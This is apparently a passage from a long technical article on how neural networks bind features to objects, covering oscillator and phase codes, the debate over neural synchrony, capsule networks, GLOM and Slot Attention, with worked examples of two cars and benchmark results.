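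Multiplying a feature vector by its arrow gives a tensor product whose role vector has only two entries. If both cars had steel wheels, a single steel unit would receive the arrows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which add up to zero. Networks for images avoid most such collisions by having separate units at each location. With a wheel unit at each of the eight wheel positions, three might be in phase with the red body and four with the blue one, which is enough to identify the red car as the one missing a wheel.

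### From phases to rotating vectors

Sindy Löwe and colleagues built this code into a trained network in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022). An autoencoder learns to compress an input and reconstruct it. This one computes with complex numbers, which have a length and an angle like the arrows above. After training without object labels, its angles differ between the objects in a scene. A successor, *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), allows directions in more than two dimensions and weakens the connections between features that point in different directions. The network in *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) starts with random phases and revises them over several passes, so each phase provisionally assigns a feature to an object.

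These models worked mainly on simple synthetic images. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, scaled the idea up with a rule from physics. The Kuramoto model describes how connected oscillators fall into step:

speed of θᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and *J*ᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator *j*. If two oscillators with the same natural speed start at 0° and 90° and *J* is 1, each moves towards the other until they meet halfway. If *J* is −1, they move apart until they are 180° from each other. Positive connections between patches of the same car and negative ones between patches of different cars would thus produce two groups.

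Miyato and colleagues replace each phase with a vector **x**ᵢ of length 1, which has four dimensions in their experiments on finding objects. The network processes an image as follows:

1. It computes an input vector **c**ᵢ for each oscillator from the image patch and points the oscillators in random directions.
2. For each oscillator, it adds up the input and the pull of the others, **c**ᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ**x**ⱼ, where each *J*ᵢⱼ is now a matrix.
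3. It keeps only the part of this sum at right angles to **x**ᵢ, since a push along the vector cannot turn it, and adds a learned rotation Ωᵢ**x**ᵢ.
4. It moves **x**ᵢ a small step in the resulting direction and rescales it to length 1.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, usually eight times, it takes weighted sums of the oscillators and passes on the lengths of these sums.

The last step turns the oscillators' agreement into ordinary numbers by taking the lengths of their weighted sums. With equal weights, two aligned oscillators give a sum of length 2, and two opposed ones give 0. In the most successful version, attention sets the connections and recomputes them at every step from the oscillators' current directions, so an early alignment can affect later ones. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) treats attention as a step that pulls each token's phases towards those of the tokens it attends to.

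### How well the groups match objects

Miyato and colleagues trained the network without object labels to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. They then clustered the final outputs and compared the clusters with the true outlines of the objects, using a score called FG-ARI that is 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. CLEVRTex, the hardest of the synthetic datasets, shows up to ten textured objects against textured backgrounds. They also tested the trained model on scenes with unfamiliar shapes and materials, and on scenes where objects and background have similar textures. The usual baseline is Slot Attention, which gives each object a separate vector. ISA-TS is a later model of the same family.

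| Model | CLEVRTex | Unfamiliar shapes and materials | Camouflaged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 62.4 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| ISA-TS | 92.9 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| Kuramoto network | 88.5 | 87.7 | 77.0 |

On photographs, the researchers measured how well the clusters overlapped with the true outlines of objects. The Kuramoto network had the best overlap on the Pascal VOC dataset, at 52.0 out of 100, but scored 31.3 on the more varied COCO dataset, where the best slot-based model reached 35.0. Its scores rose to 60.3 on Pascal VOC and 40.3 on COCO when the true outlines joined all objects of the same class into one region. Larger regions may be easier to match, but the difference could also mean that the network tends to merge neighbouring objects of the same kind, such as two similar cars.

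Synchronisation contributes to these results. Replacing the Kuramoto update with a conventional one lowered the CLEVRTex score from 80.5 to 66.2, in a comparison that used coarser outputs than the table above. Leaving out only the projection in step 3 lowered it to 79.0, so most of the benefit seems to come from holding the vectors at length 1. Reducing the vectors to two dimensions, which is closest to a literal phase, lowered the score to 44.6. Miyato and colleagues attribute this drop to a poor fit to the training data. Whatever the cause, the good results come from using directions in four dimensions, so they only weakly support the simple phase code.

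The clustering algorithm also requires the number of clusters in advance, which was 11 for CLEVRTex. It uses the lengths from step 5, so the scores show that the outputs differ between objects, but not that each object settles on its own phase. The experiments also do not show whether the network would group a wheel with its car while still keeping the wheel distinct, because the true outlines were of whole objects.

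Because every oscillator has length 1, none can represent how strongly a feature is present, as Miyato and colleagues acknowledge. Even an oscillator for a missing wheel still points in some direction. The network could record the wheel's absence in the input vectors **c**ᵢ, whose length can vary. In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) develop a theory of networks that divide these roles, in which ordinary units represent intensity and oscillators help route information between them.

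### How many phases, and who reads them

The number of groups that fit on a circle depends on how precise the phases are. If they scatter with a standard deviation of 10° and neighbouring groups must be six standard deviations apart, six groups fit. Brains may have room for fewer. The gamma rhythm, which is the one most often linked to binding, runs at 30 to 80 cycles per second, so each cycle lasts 12.5 to 33 milliseconds. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, describes recordings from monkeys in which the signals for two remembered items were about 5 milliseconds apart. At that spacing, a cycle has room for two to six items.

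Extra dimensions help because they allow more directions to be equally far apart, up to three in a plane and up to five in four dimensions. The basic Kuramoto network for CLEVRTex also has 64 oscillators at each patch, so two objects can share a direction in some oscillators and still differ in others.

A later layer has to compare phases to make use of them. One way is to add the arrows for "red" and "steel wheels" and measure the length of the sum, which is 2 in the original scene and 0 after the swap. But this requires a separate readout for every pair of features, which brings back the large numbers of dedicated units. A more economical way is to choose a reference phase, such as that of the red body, and let each feature through according to how well it matches:

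passed strength = *a* × max(0, cos(θ − θ_ref))

With the red body as reference, this passes steel at full strength and blocks gold. Switching the reference to the blue body does the reverse, so the same wheel detector can serve both cars. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* quotes an early conjecture about a similar mechanism in the brain, in which signals that arrive together add up more effectively, so timing could steer the signals from different objects along different paths.

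Nesting is harder, because a bolt must be linked to both its wheel and its car, and a phase normally supplies only one link. One could place the red car's wheels at −30°, −10°, 10° and 30° and the blue car's around 180°, so that reading the phase coarsely would identify the car and reading it finely would identify the wheel. But neighbouring wheels are only 20° apart, and with the scatter assumed above, the network would often confuse them.

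A second variable avoids this problem. Each bolt could have one phase for its wheel and another for its car, or a slow rhythm could separate the cars while a fast one separates the wheels within each slow cycle. Geoffrey Hinton's GLOM design likewise has a separate vector for each level of the hierarchy. The oscillators of Miyato and colleagues have enough dimensions to hold two labels, but their training does not require them to hold both.

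### The dispute over the brain

The early evidence on whether brains group features by timing came from cats. In 1989, Charles Gray and colleagues found that cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) synchronised more strongly when they responded to one long bar of light than when they responded to two shorter ones. Later studies found stronger synchrony between cells responding to the same surface.

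Roelfsema nevertheless argues that synchrony cannot do the binding. Gamma synchrony disappears between cells more than a few millimetres apart, but the cells responding to different parts of a large object can be centimetres apart. For the cars, this would rule out a direct link between a front wheel and a rear one. In a task where monkeys had to follow one curve and ignore another, V1 cells synchronised only weakly, and in one monkey they did not synchronise. Cells responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than cells responding to different curves.

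The effect of synchrony on other cells is also in doubt. Fries (2015) proposed in *Rhythms For Cognition* that synchronised signals are effective because they arrive before the inhibition that follows each burst of excitation. Roelfsema counters with an experiment in which Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to trigger activity in the visual cortex of mice. The mice detected a given number of nerve impulses equally well whether these came in a short burst or were spread over 100 milliseconds.

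Roelfsema proposes instead that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of the cells that respond to them. Attending to the red car might change the strengths of red, blue, steel and gold from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 2, 1), or to (2, 1, 1, 2) if the wheels are swapped. The strengths now distinguish the scenes without any phases, but this binds only the attended car's features. The blue car's features are bound when attention moves to it.

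In the curve-following task, V1 cells did fire more for the target curve, and the increase spread along the curve from its starting point. People also take longer to judge whether two points lie on the same object when the points are further apart. The strongest evidence for a causal role comes from mice. When researchers silenced V1 just after its initial response, the animals could still detect a pattern on a plain grey background but could no longer separate a textured figure from a textured background. This shows that the later activity is necessary for this separation, but silencing the cells removes both their timing and their firing rates, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

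Firing rates are also ambiguous, because cells fire more when an object has high contrast as well as when it is attended. Roelfsema answers that attention affects some cells much more than others, so the brain could separate the two effects by comparing the cells' responses.

Defenders of synchrony have since argued that its dependence on distance is useful. In *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that coupled oscillators synchronise only if their connection is strong enough to overcome the difference in their natural frequencies. Two Kuramoto oscillators with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and equal connections of strength *J* synchronise if |ω₁ − ω₂| ≤ 2*J*. In V1, oscillation frequency depends on contrast and connections weaken with distance, so elements should synchronise only if they are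 close together and similar in contrast, which is a reasonable rule for finding the edge of a surface.

To test this, eight people judged whether a rectangle hidden in a field of small striped rings was upright or on its side. The rings in the rectangle varied less in contrast than those around it. Increasing the variation within the rectangle by one standard deviation reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 44%, and a similar increase in the spacing of the rings reduced them by 23%. A simulation of V1, with connection strengths estimated from macaque recordings, synchronised most in the conditions where people did best. Its synchrony predicted their answers somewhat better than two simple measures of its firing rates did.

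Karimian and colleagues measured synchrony in the simulation, not in their participants' brains, and they accept that a more sophisticated model based on firing rates might perform as well. Their task also used a compact patch of texture. If synchrony depends on distance as they propose, it could help find the surface of a wheel, but grouping four wheels at the corners of a car would need an additional mechanism.

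Scholte and de Haan (2026), in *Beyond binding*, doubt that the brain needs a special binding operation for most of what it sees. Cells in the visual cortex respond to mixtures of features, and many natural combinations can be read directly from their joint activity. They think attention and feedback between cells become necessary when the usual regularities fail or a task asks about a relation. In their example, recognising a hand is easy, but deciding whose hand it is requires attention and feedback. By the same reasoning, a brain could recognise a gold wheel without special binding but would need it to determine which car the wheel is on.

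## Parts that vote for wholes: capsule networks and GLOM

To determine which car a wheel is on, a network has to represent a structure that differs from image to image. One picture might show two cars with four wheels each, and the next a single car with three. Each picture corresponds to a tree, with the scene at the top, then the cars, the wheels and the bolts. An ordinary computer program builds this tree by setting aside memory for every car and wheel and storing pointers between them. A neural network can't easily do the same because what a neuron represents depends on its connection weights, which change too slowly for the network to assign a new group of neurons to each wheel that comes into view.

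Geoffrey Hinton took up this difficulty in 1990 in *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks*. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) cites that paper for the idea that a network can change which things in the world its levels represent, so the same neurons could represent a star at one time and an atomic nucleus at another. For example, a network with three levels might first use them for the scene, the cars and the wheels. To look for a missing bolt, it would move everything up a level, using the cars' level for the wheels and the wheels' level for the bolts. It would then have to store the earlier assignment, or it could find the loose wheel but no longer represent which car it is on.

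### Routing by agreement

Capsule networks avoid building the tree from scratch by preparing every node in advance. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) divide each layer into small groups of neurons called capsules. Each capsule stands for one kind of part or object in one region of the image. The length of its activation vector, always below 1, gives the probability that the part or object is present, and the vector's direction describes properties such as pose (position, size and orientation).

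A wheel's pose implies where its car must be. The spatial relation between the two stays the same from any viewpoint, so a fixed matrix of learned weights can express it. The network uses these matrices as follows:

1. For each part *i* and each possible whole *j*, it multiplies the part's vector **u**ᵢ by a learned matrix **W**ᵢⱼ. The result, **û**ⱼ|ᵢ = **W**ᵢⱼ**u**ᵢ, is the part's vote for the whole.
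2. It divides a total weight of 1 for each part among the possible wholes: *c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ). The scores *b*ᵢⱼ start at zero, so the weights start out equal.
3. For each whole, it adds up the weighted votes, **s**ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ**û**ⱼ|ᵢ, and shrinks the sum to a length below 1 without turning it: **v**ⱼ = (|**s**ⱼ|² / (1 + |**s**ⱼ|²)) × (**s**ⱼ / |**s**ⱼ|).
4. It adds the scalar product of **û**ⱼ|ᵢ and **v**ⱼ to the score *b*ᵢⱼ, which favours wholes that point in the same direction as the vote. It then returns to step 2, usually for three rounds in all.

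Suppose the two cars are parked nose to tail, and one wheel could be either the red car's front wheel or the blue car's rear wheel. Each car has its own capsule, and the vectors have only two entries to keep the arithmetic short. The other parts of each car contribute a fixed (2, 0) to its capsule. The wheel's vote for the red car is (2, 0), which matches the contribution from that car's other parts. Its vote for the blue car is (0, 2), because the wheel could belong to the blue car only if that car stood at a different angle.

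| | Red car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel's weight at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the weighted votes | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Car's vector after shrinking | (0.90, 0) | (0.75, 0.37) |
| Agreement with the wheel's vote | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| Wheel's new weight | 0.74 | 0.26 |

A second round raises the red car's share to 0.92. The weights therefore record the pairing that a plain sum of features loses. The sum in step 3 resembles matrix binding, except that its weights depend on the image. In a transformer, each receiving token divides a total of 1 among its sources, so two tokens can both draw heavily on the same source. In capsule routing, each part instead divides its weight among the wholes, which pushes each wheel towards a single car.

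If the red car is missing a wheel, its vector may hardly change, because the votes of the remaining parts still agree. The missing wheel would show up one layer down, where only three active wheel capsules send most of their weight to the red car.

### At most one of each kind

Sabour and colleagues assume that each location in an image contains at most one instance of the kind of thing a capsule represents. This eliminates the binding problem inside a capsule, because all the properties in its vector belong to that one instance. They based the assumption on crowding, the difficulty people have identifying an object when others are close to it.

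Two cars close together can violate it. Capsules in higher layers cover larger regions, and if both cars fall within one region, they have to share a car capsule, so all eight wheels vote for the same capsule. That capsule might describe whichever car gets more consistent votes, or a blend in which the steel and gold wheels belong to neither car. The network that Sabour and colleagues tested had one top-level capsule for each of the ten digits, covering the whole image. It could represent a 3 and a 7 together but not two 7s, and they never tested it on images with two digits of the same class.

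The capsule network was tested on pairs of different handwritten digits, overlaid so that the boxes around them overlapped by 80% on average. The strokes are the parts, and some could belong to either digit. The network's error rate was 5.2% with three rounds of routing and 7.5% with one round, which leaves all the weights equal. A convolutional network with about twice as many parameters had an error rate of 8.1%. The capsule network could also use each digit's capsule to redraw that digit separately, and it could assign the same pixel to both digits where they overlapped.

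Capsule networks lost their advantage over convolutional networks when Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, gave a plain convolutional network the same large filters. The convolutional network named the overlapping digits correctly 97.11% of the time, against 95.18% for the capsule network. Routing did help the capsule network, raising its accuracy from 90.07% to 93.26% in a run with less training data. But making the parts share their matrices lowered accuracy more than removing the routing did, and Gu and colleagues attribute most of the capsule network's success to the capacity of those matrices. Both studies scored how well the networks named the digits, so they test the assignment of strokes only indirectly.

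### Wholes that predict their parts

*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) provides a more direct test. Its model learns without labels and predicts parts from objects, instead of objects from parts. Each object capsule holds a matrix for the object's pose relative to the viewer. The model multiplies this matrix by another for each part's place on the object to predict where that part should appear. It then assigns each part to the object that best predicts it.

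In the first experiment, the parts were up to 11 points in a plane, the corners of two squares and a triangle. Each shape appeared in about half of the examples, at a random size, angle and position. The best model assigned 2.8% of the points to the wrong shape. A baseline with the same encoder, which predicted the points directly rather than through an object's pose, got 26% wrong. The task resembles the two cars, because the corners differ only in position and two of the wholes are of the same kind. It was easier in that the model received exact coordinates instead of an image, the shapes were always familiar, and one object capsule was available for each shape.

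Predicting parts from wholes is also useful for detecting the missing wheel. The model estimates how likely each predicted part is to exist. A capsule for the red car could therefore predict a front left wheel where the image has none, and this mismatch would show which car is missing a wheel and where.

For images, Kosiorek and colleagues added a first stage that finds parts by fitting small learned templates to the pixels. This stage uses each template at most once per image, so a car with four identical wheels would need four wheel templates, and the two cars would need eight. The complete model sorted handwritten digits into their classes with 98.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 55% on photographed house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Kosiorek and colleagues attributed the CIFAR-10 result to varied backgrounds and to templates too rigid for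 real objects.

### Why capsules did not scale

Capsule networks in general have had difficulty with photographs. By 2023 the best capsule model had reached 60.07% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while the best transformers and convolutional networks were above 90%. Researchers have offered several explanations. One is that routing contributes little. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) compared five routing methods with two alternatives, fixed equal weights and random weights. On CIFAR-10, the original capsule network scored 90.86% with equal weights, 88.41% after three rounds of routing and 86.49% after ten. Only one of the five methods beat both alternatives, by a fraction of a point. Networks trained with routing also did about as well when tested with equal weights instead.

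Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for the tree of parts and wholes in 121 versions of the original design. In a five-layer network trained on single digits, they measured how much each capsule's routing varied between images. Capsules in the second and third layers effectively had fewer than two destinations each, out of 16 capsules in the layer above. The connections were therefore nearly the same whatever the image showed, and did not form a tree that changes with the input.

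Many capsules had also stopped responding to any image, including 63% of those in the fourth layer. They do not recover because training changes a capsule's outgoing weights in proportion to its activity, and the correction that reaches the capsule is proportional to those weights. Once the activity and the weights are both close to zero, neither changes much. Adding layers made the problem worse, so the networks could not become deep enough for a hierarchy with several levels.

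These results count against routing by agreement as people have trained it, but they are weaker evidence about its use for binding. Most of the images contained one object, which the networks only had to name, so those images did not test whether routing could assign a wheel to the right one of two cars. In the test with two overlapping digits, routing did help. The older routing methods also needed too much memory to train on images of ImageNet size, as Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) found in *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*.

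Everett and colleagues tried to address the scaling problem by training a capsule network to fill in hidden patches of images before training it to classify them. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 82.1% on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. However, their network computes its routing weights directly from each capsule, without checking for agreement. It also connects capsules only within the same patch until the last layer, which averages over all patches. The result shows that capsules can benefit from better training, but not that they can assign a wheel to a car several patches wide.

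Another reply is to build more of the tree into the architecture. *ParseCaps* (2024) reports 84.32% accuracy on distorted digits after training on undistorted ones, compared with 79.00% for a capsule network without the tree-like structure. Gu and colleagues' simple convolutional network had already reached 94.11% on the same kind of test.

Hinton came to think the problem was that each capsule specialised in one kind of part. The designer has to decide whether a car's headlight and an eye are the same kind. If one capsule handles both, its activity doesn't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face. With separate capsules, the network can't reuse what the two parts have in common. One alternative is a set of identical capsules that can each represent anything, as in Slot Attention, but then the network has to assign parts to capsules. Hinton instead gave every location its own capsule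 that can represent anything.

### GLOM: islands of identical vectors

GLOM, which Hinton proposed in 2021, was a design and not a working system. It divides the image into locations and gives each one a stack of vectors, one for every level of the hierarchy. About five levels would be reasonable. A location on the red car's front left wheel might have one vector each for a bolt, the wheel, the red car and the scene.

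Every location on the red car has the same car vector, and every location on its front left wheel has the same wheel vector. Hinton calls such a group of locations an island. Small islands at the wheel level lie within larger ones at the car level, and this nesting forms the tree. To find which car has the gold wheels, one reads the car vector at a location that has a gold wheel vector. That car vector is the blue car's in the original scene and the red car's after the swap.

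GLOM starts without knowing where the islands are and forms them over several steps. At each step, the new vector at a given level and location is a weighted average of four things:

- a neural network's prediction from the level below at the same location
- another network's prediction from the level above
- the vector's previous value
- an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby locations

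The last average gives more weight to similar vectors. If *L*ₓ is the vector at location *x*, the weight on location *y* is

*w*ₓᵧ = exp(β *L*ₓ · *L*ᵧ) / Σ_z exp(β *L*ₓ · *L*_z)

where β controls how strongly similarity counts. With β = 3, a neighbour whose scalar product with *L*ₓ is 1 gets about 20 times the weight of a neighbour whose scalar product is 0. Similar vectors therefore pull each other closer together, while dissimilar ones have little influence on each other.

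In GLOM, each location constructs its own vector for the whole, so the network doesn't have to assign each part to one of several capsules. GLOM also makes a weaker assumption than capsule networks do. It assumes that a location holds at most one thing at each level, which is true of opaque objects if the locations are small enough. Two identical red cars side by side can form separate islands because an object's vector includes its pose. The four wheels of one car can share a car vector without touching each other.

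An object made of differently coloured parts has what Hinton calls a compound colour. At the car level, the vector at every location on the red car could represent the colour "red and steel", even on the tyres. This alone would not distinguish a red car with steel wheels from a steel car with red wheels, the same confusion as before. The vectors one level down distinguish them because they represent the colour of the part at each location.

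A missing wheel would produce conflicting predictions. From the red car's vector and a location under its front left corner, the downward network would predict a wheel, while the prediction from below would reflect the empty space. This conflict would be enough to locate the gap, but GLOM's training favours agreement between such predictions and each step averages them, so something would have to detect the conflict before it faded.

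### Attempts to build GLOM

*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) presents Agglomerator, a working image classifier based on the proposal. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.15%, about the same as that of capsule networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its error rate was 40.97%, half that of a capsule network but well above the 27.76% of a standard convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.

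Garau and colleagues also drew the vectors for a few images. Neighbouring locations had little in common at the lowest level, but formed several islands at the middle levels and two at the top, one for the object and one for the background. These pictures match Hinton's description, but the researchers did not measure how well the islands matched the true outlines of parts. The error rates don't show this either, because a network can evidently classify CIFAR-10 images equally well without the attention between locations, which is supposed to create the islands. Removing it changed the error only from 12.8% to 12.7% in a shorter training run. According to *FedPartWhole* (2024), later work found that Agglomerator failed on complex natural images such as ImageNet's, and proposed training it to imitate models already trained on large datasets.

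*Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, October 2026) proposes a different code for the levels. In Modi and Rawat's earlier GLOM-style system, the asynchronous perception machine, the vectors became too alike when the system had to represent several levels. Their new proposal, which borrows from oscillatory neurons, lets the vectors for a part and its whole both rotate but keeps a fixed angle between them, which they call a canonical lock. If a wheel stays 30° ahead of its car, a red car at 0° has wheels at 30° and a blue car at 180° has wheels at 210°. The lock would then mark the relation between wheel and car, and the absolute angle would show which car it is. Something would still have to keep the two cars' angles different. Modi and Rawat leave their quantitative results to a later paper, so there is no evidence yet of how well the locks work.

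### Parts in an explicit graph

The tree is much easier to represent outside the network. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (Foo, Hsu and Lee, 2025) stores it as a graph, the kind of data structure with pointers that Hinton's designs are meant to avoid. The paper's method, ECO-Net, first uses a conventional algorithm to divide each image into regions, which serve as parts. It describes a part's shape by the vectors from its centre to points on its boundary, and the relation between two parts by the vector from one centre to the other.

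ECO-Net then looks for combinations that recur. If a round part appears below a long one in one image, and a similar pair appears in a similar arrangement elsewhere, ECO-Net joins the two parts into an object. Further matches add more parts to the same object. The time needed to check every combination grows exponentially with the number of connections, so the method compares only neighbouring parts, two at a time. Its running time for *n* parts then grows in proportion to *n*² log *n*. A memory stores the objects found so far and counts how often each one occurs.

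Foo and colleagues compared the objects ECO-Net found with their true outlines or, for images of crowded shop shelves, with bounding boxes. ECO-Net separated the objects perfectly in every test image of Tetrominoes, a dataset of coloured Tetris-like shapes, even where pieces of the same colour touched. On the shop shelves, its overlap score was more than double that of every competing method. It also did best on two sets of natural photographs, but for those it combined the shape descriptions with features from DINO, a pretrained vision model.

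The graph would keep the two cars apart as long as the wheels recur in the same position relative to the bodywork. If a gold wheel were next to the red car's bumper, the graph would not assign it to the red car, because that arrangement would be rare in other images. But if the training images always showed the two cars bumper to bumper, the method could merge them into one object with eight wheels. The shape descriptions also leave out colour, so the graph would need an extra label on each wheel to record whether it is steel or gold.

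Foo and colleagues also tested objects that were up to 75% hidden, and scored the methods on how well they filled in the hidden parts. ECO-Net again scored highest. But a method that completes a car from memory may give the car with a missing wheel its fourth wheel back, even when the wheel has come off rather than being hidden.

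## Slot Attention: a separate vector for each object

Slot Attention uses the identical, general-purpose vectors that Hinton decided against. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). They call these vectors slots, and each slot should end up holding one object. Ideally, the scene with the two cars becomes one slot with *r* + *s* and another with *b* + *g*. After the wheels change places, the slots hold *r* + *g* and *b* + *s*. The network still adds features together, but only within a car, so the slots preserve which wheels belong to which car. Side by side, the slots form a tensor product in which the role is the number of the slot.

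### How the slots form

A convolutional network first computes a feature vector **x**ᵢ for each location in the image, including a code for the location's position. Slot Attention then works as follows:

1. It draws a random starting vector **s**ⱼ for each slot. All the draws come from one Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns.
2. It uses learned matrices to compute a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ for each location and a query **q**ⱼ for each slot. The score for a location and a slot is *M*ᵢⱼ = **k**ᵢ · **q**ⱼ / √*D*, where *D* is the length of these vectors.
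3. It divides a total of 1 for each location among the slots: *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ).
4. For each slot, it averages the values of all locations, weighted by the slot's shares: **u**ⱼ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ**v**ᵢ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ.
5. It updates each slot from its old vector and **u**ⱼ, using a small recurrent network that learns how much of the old vector to keep. It then returns to step 2, for three rounds in all.

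The published version also rescales the vectors at several points, adds a tiny constant to the shares to avoid dividing by zero, and can pass each updated slot through another small network. Every slot uses the same learned weights.

Step 3 makes the slots compete for each location, much as wholes compete for parts in capsule routing. When Locatello and colleagues instead divided each slot's attention among the locations, as ordinary attention does, performance fell significantly.

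When the network is trained without labels, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that indicates where the picture applies. The network combines the pictures according to their masks, and the squared error between the result and the original image is the only training signal. This signal does not specify that slots should represent objects, and Locatello and colleagues point out that the method could equally well group locations by colour or by region. It finds objects only if dividing the image into objects makes it easier to reconstruct.

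### Why the starting vectors are random

Suppose the two cars are identical and cover the same number of locations. To keep the arithmetic short, we describe each location by a single number, −1 on the left car and +1 on the right. Slots A and B start at 0.2 and −0.1. The score for a location and a slot is three times the product of their numbers, and each slot moves straight to its weighted average.

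| Round | A's share of the right car | A's share of the left car | Slot A afterwards | Slot B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

A small initial difference between the slots grows until each slot has one car. If both slots start at 0.2, each takes half of each car, both move to 0, and they stay equal in every later round. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that reordering the starting vectors reorders the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Swapping two equal starting vectors has no effect, so the two final slots must also be equal.

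Learning a different starting vector for each slot would also break the tie, but the network could then use only as many slots as it had in training. With a shared distribution, it can draw starting vectors for any number of slots. Giving each slot its own starting distribution slightly improved results when the network learned from labelled objects but worsened them when it learned without labels.

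Random starting vectors are not enough on their own. If corresponding locations on the two cars had exactly the same features, every slot would take equal shares of both cars, whatever its starting vector. The position codes prevent this, and the network was clearly worse at finding objects without them.

### From simple scenes to photographs

The first tests used computer-generated images of plain geometric objects. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8 out of 100 on FG-ARI, a measure of grouping. IODINE, an older and slower model, did equally well. A version of Slot Attention without the learned projections and updates, which is close to the standard clustering algorithm soft *k*-means, scored 75.5. The full model also handled scenes with up to ten objects when Locatello and colleagues raised the number of slots from 7 to 11 after training. Colour was not essential,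 since the model scored 98.5 on greyscale images.

Photographs were much harder, which *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) attributes to the training signal. Matching colours reduces the reconstruction error quickly, but objects in photographs rarely have a single colour. The paper's model, DINOSAUR, therefore reconstructs the patch features of DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. These features vary less within an object than pixels do, so a slot that covers one object can reproduce them more easily.

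Experiments with the encoder support this explanation, showing that the reconstruction target matters more than whether the encoder is pretrained. Networks trained to reconstruct pixels produced striped masks unrelated to objects, even with a pretrained DINO encoder. Networks trained to reconstruct DINO features did about as well with an encoder trained from scratch as with a pretrained one.

Most comparisons on photographs use a score called mean best overlap. To compute it, researchers match each true mask with the predicted mask that overlaps it most, divide the area the two share by the total area they cover, and average the results. The instance version uses a separate true mask for each object, and the class version uses one for all objects of the same class.

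The class and instance scores can differ widely for the two cars. If the cars are equally large and one slot covers both, the class score is 100, but the instance score is 50 because each car matches only half of the predicted mask. If each car has its own slot instead, the instance score rises to 100 and the class score falls to 50.

*MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) reports the following scores on the COCO photographs. SLATE was an earlier attempt to improve the decoder, and SPOT trains one slot model to imitate the masks of another. SPOT-M, introduced in the same paper, extends SPOT by running Slot Attention on the last four layers of the DINO encoder and merging the results.

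| Model | Class overlap | Instance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| SLATE | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| DINOSAUR | 39.7 | 31.6 |
| SPOT | 44.3 | 34.7 |
| SPOT-M | 45.5 | 34.8 |

The gains since DINOSAUR have been larger for classes than for instances. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that their model tends to put several instances of a class, such as several people, into the same slot, which they consider a general problem of such models. If the two cars share a slot, the network again loses track of which wheels belong to which car.

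The choice of decoder affects this tendency. In the DINOSAUR experiments, a decoder that treats each slot separately kept instances apart better. A transformer decoder, which uses all the slots together, produced tighter masks but more often combined objects of the same class. It raised DINOSAUR's class overlap on COCO from 30.9 to 39.7, but instance overlap only from 27.7 to 31.6.

### A slot for the wheel or for the car

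Slot Attention doesn't distinguish parts from whole objects. It divides the image into as many pieces as it has slots, so the number of slots largely determines whether a wheel gets its own slot. With three slots, the two cars and the background could have one each. With eleven, each of the eight wheels could have one, leaving two for the cars' bodywork and one for the background. With six, the outcome is hard to predict. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports that the number of slots affected whether objects stayed whole or split into parts, and that a fixed number often suited an image badly.

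If wheels and bodywork share a slot, the link between them is implicit. The slot averages the features "car", "wheels", "red" and "gold", which again leaves open whether the wheels or the bodywork are gold. This ambiguity can be avoided if the features at each location already combine "gold" with "wheel" before the slot averages them. Averaging also makes a missing wheel harder to detect. If a car covers 12 locations of bodywork and one for each of its four wheels, wheels make up a quarter of the average, and removing one lowers this to a fifth. A car with smaller wheels could produce the same change. To show that a wheel is missing, the slot would need to preserve where the wheels are. Training encourages this, because the error increases when the decoder draws a wheel that is not there.

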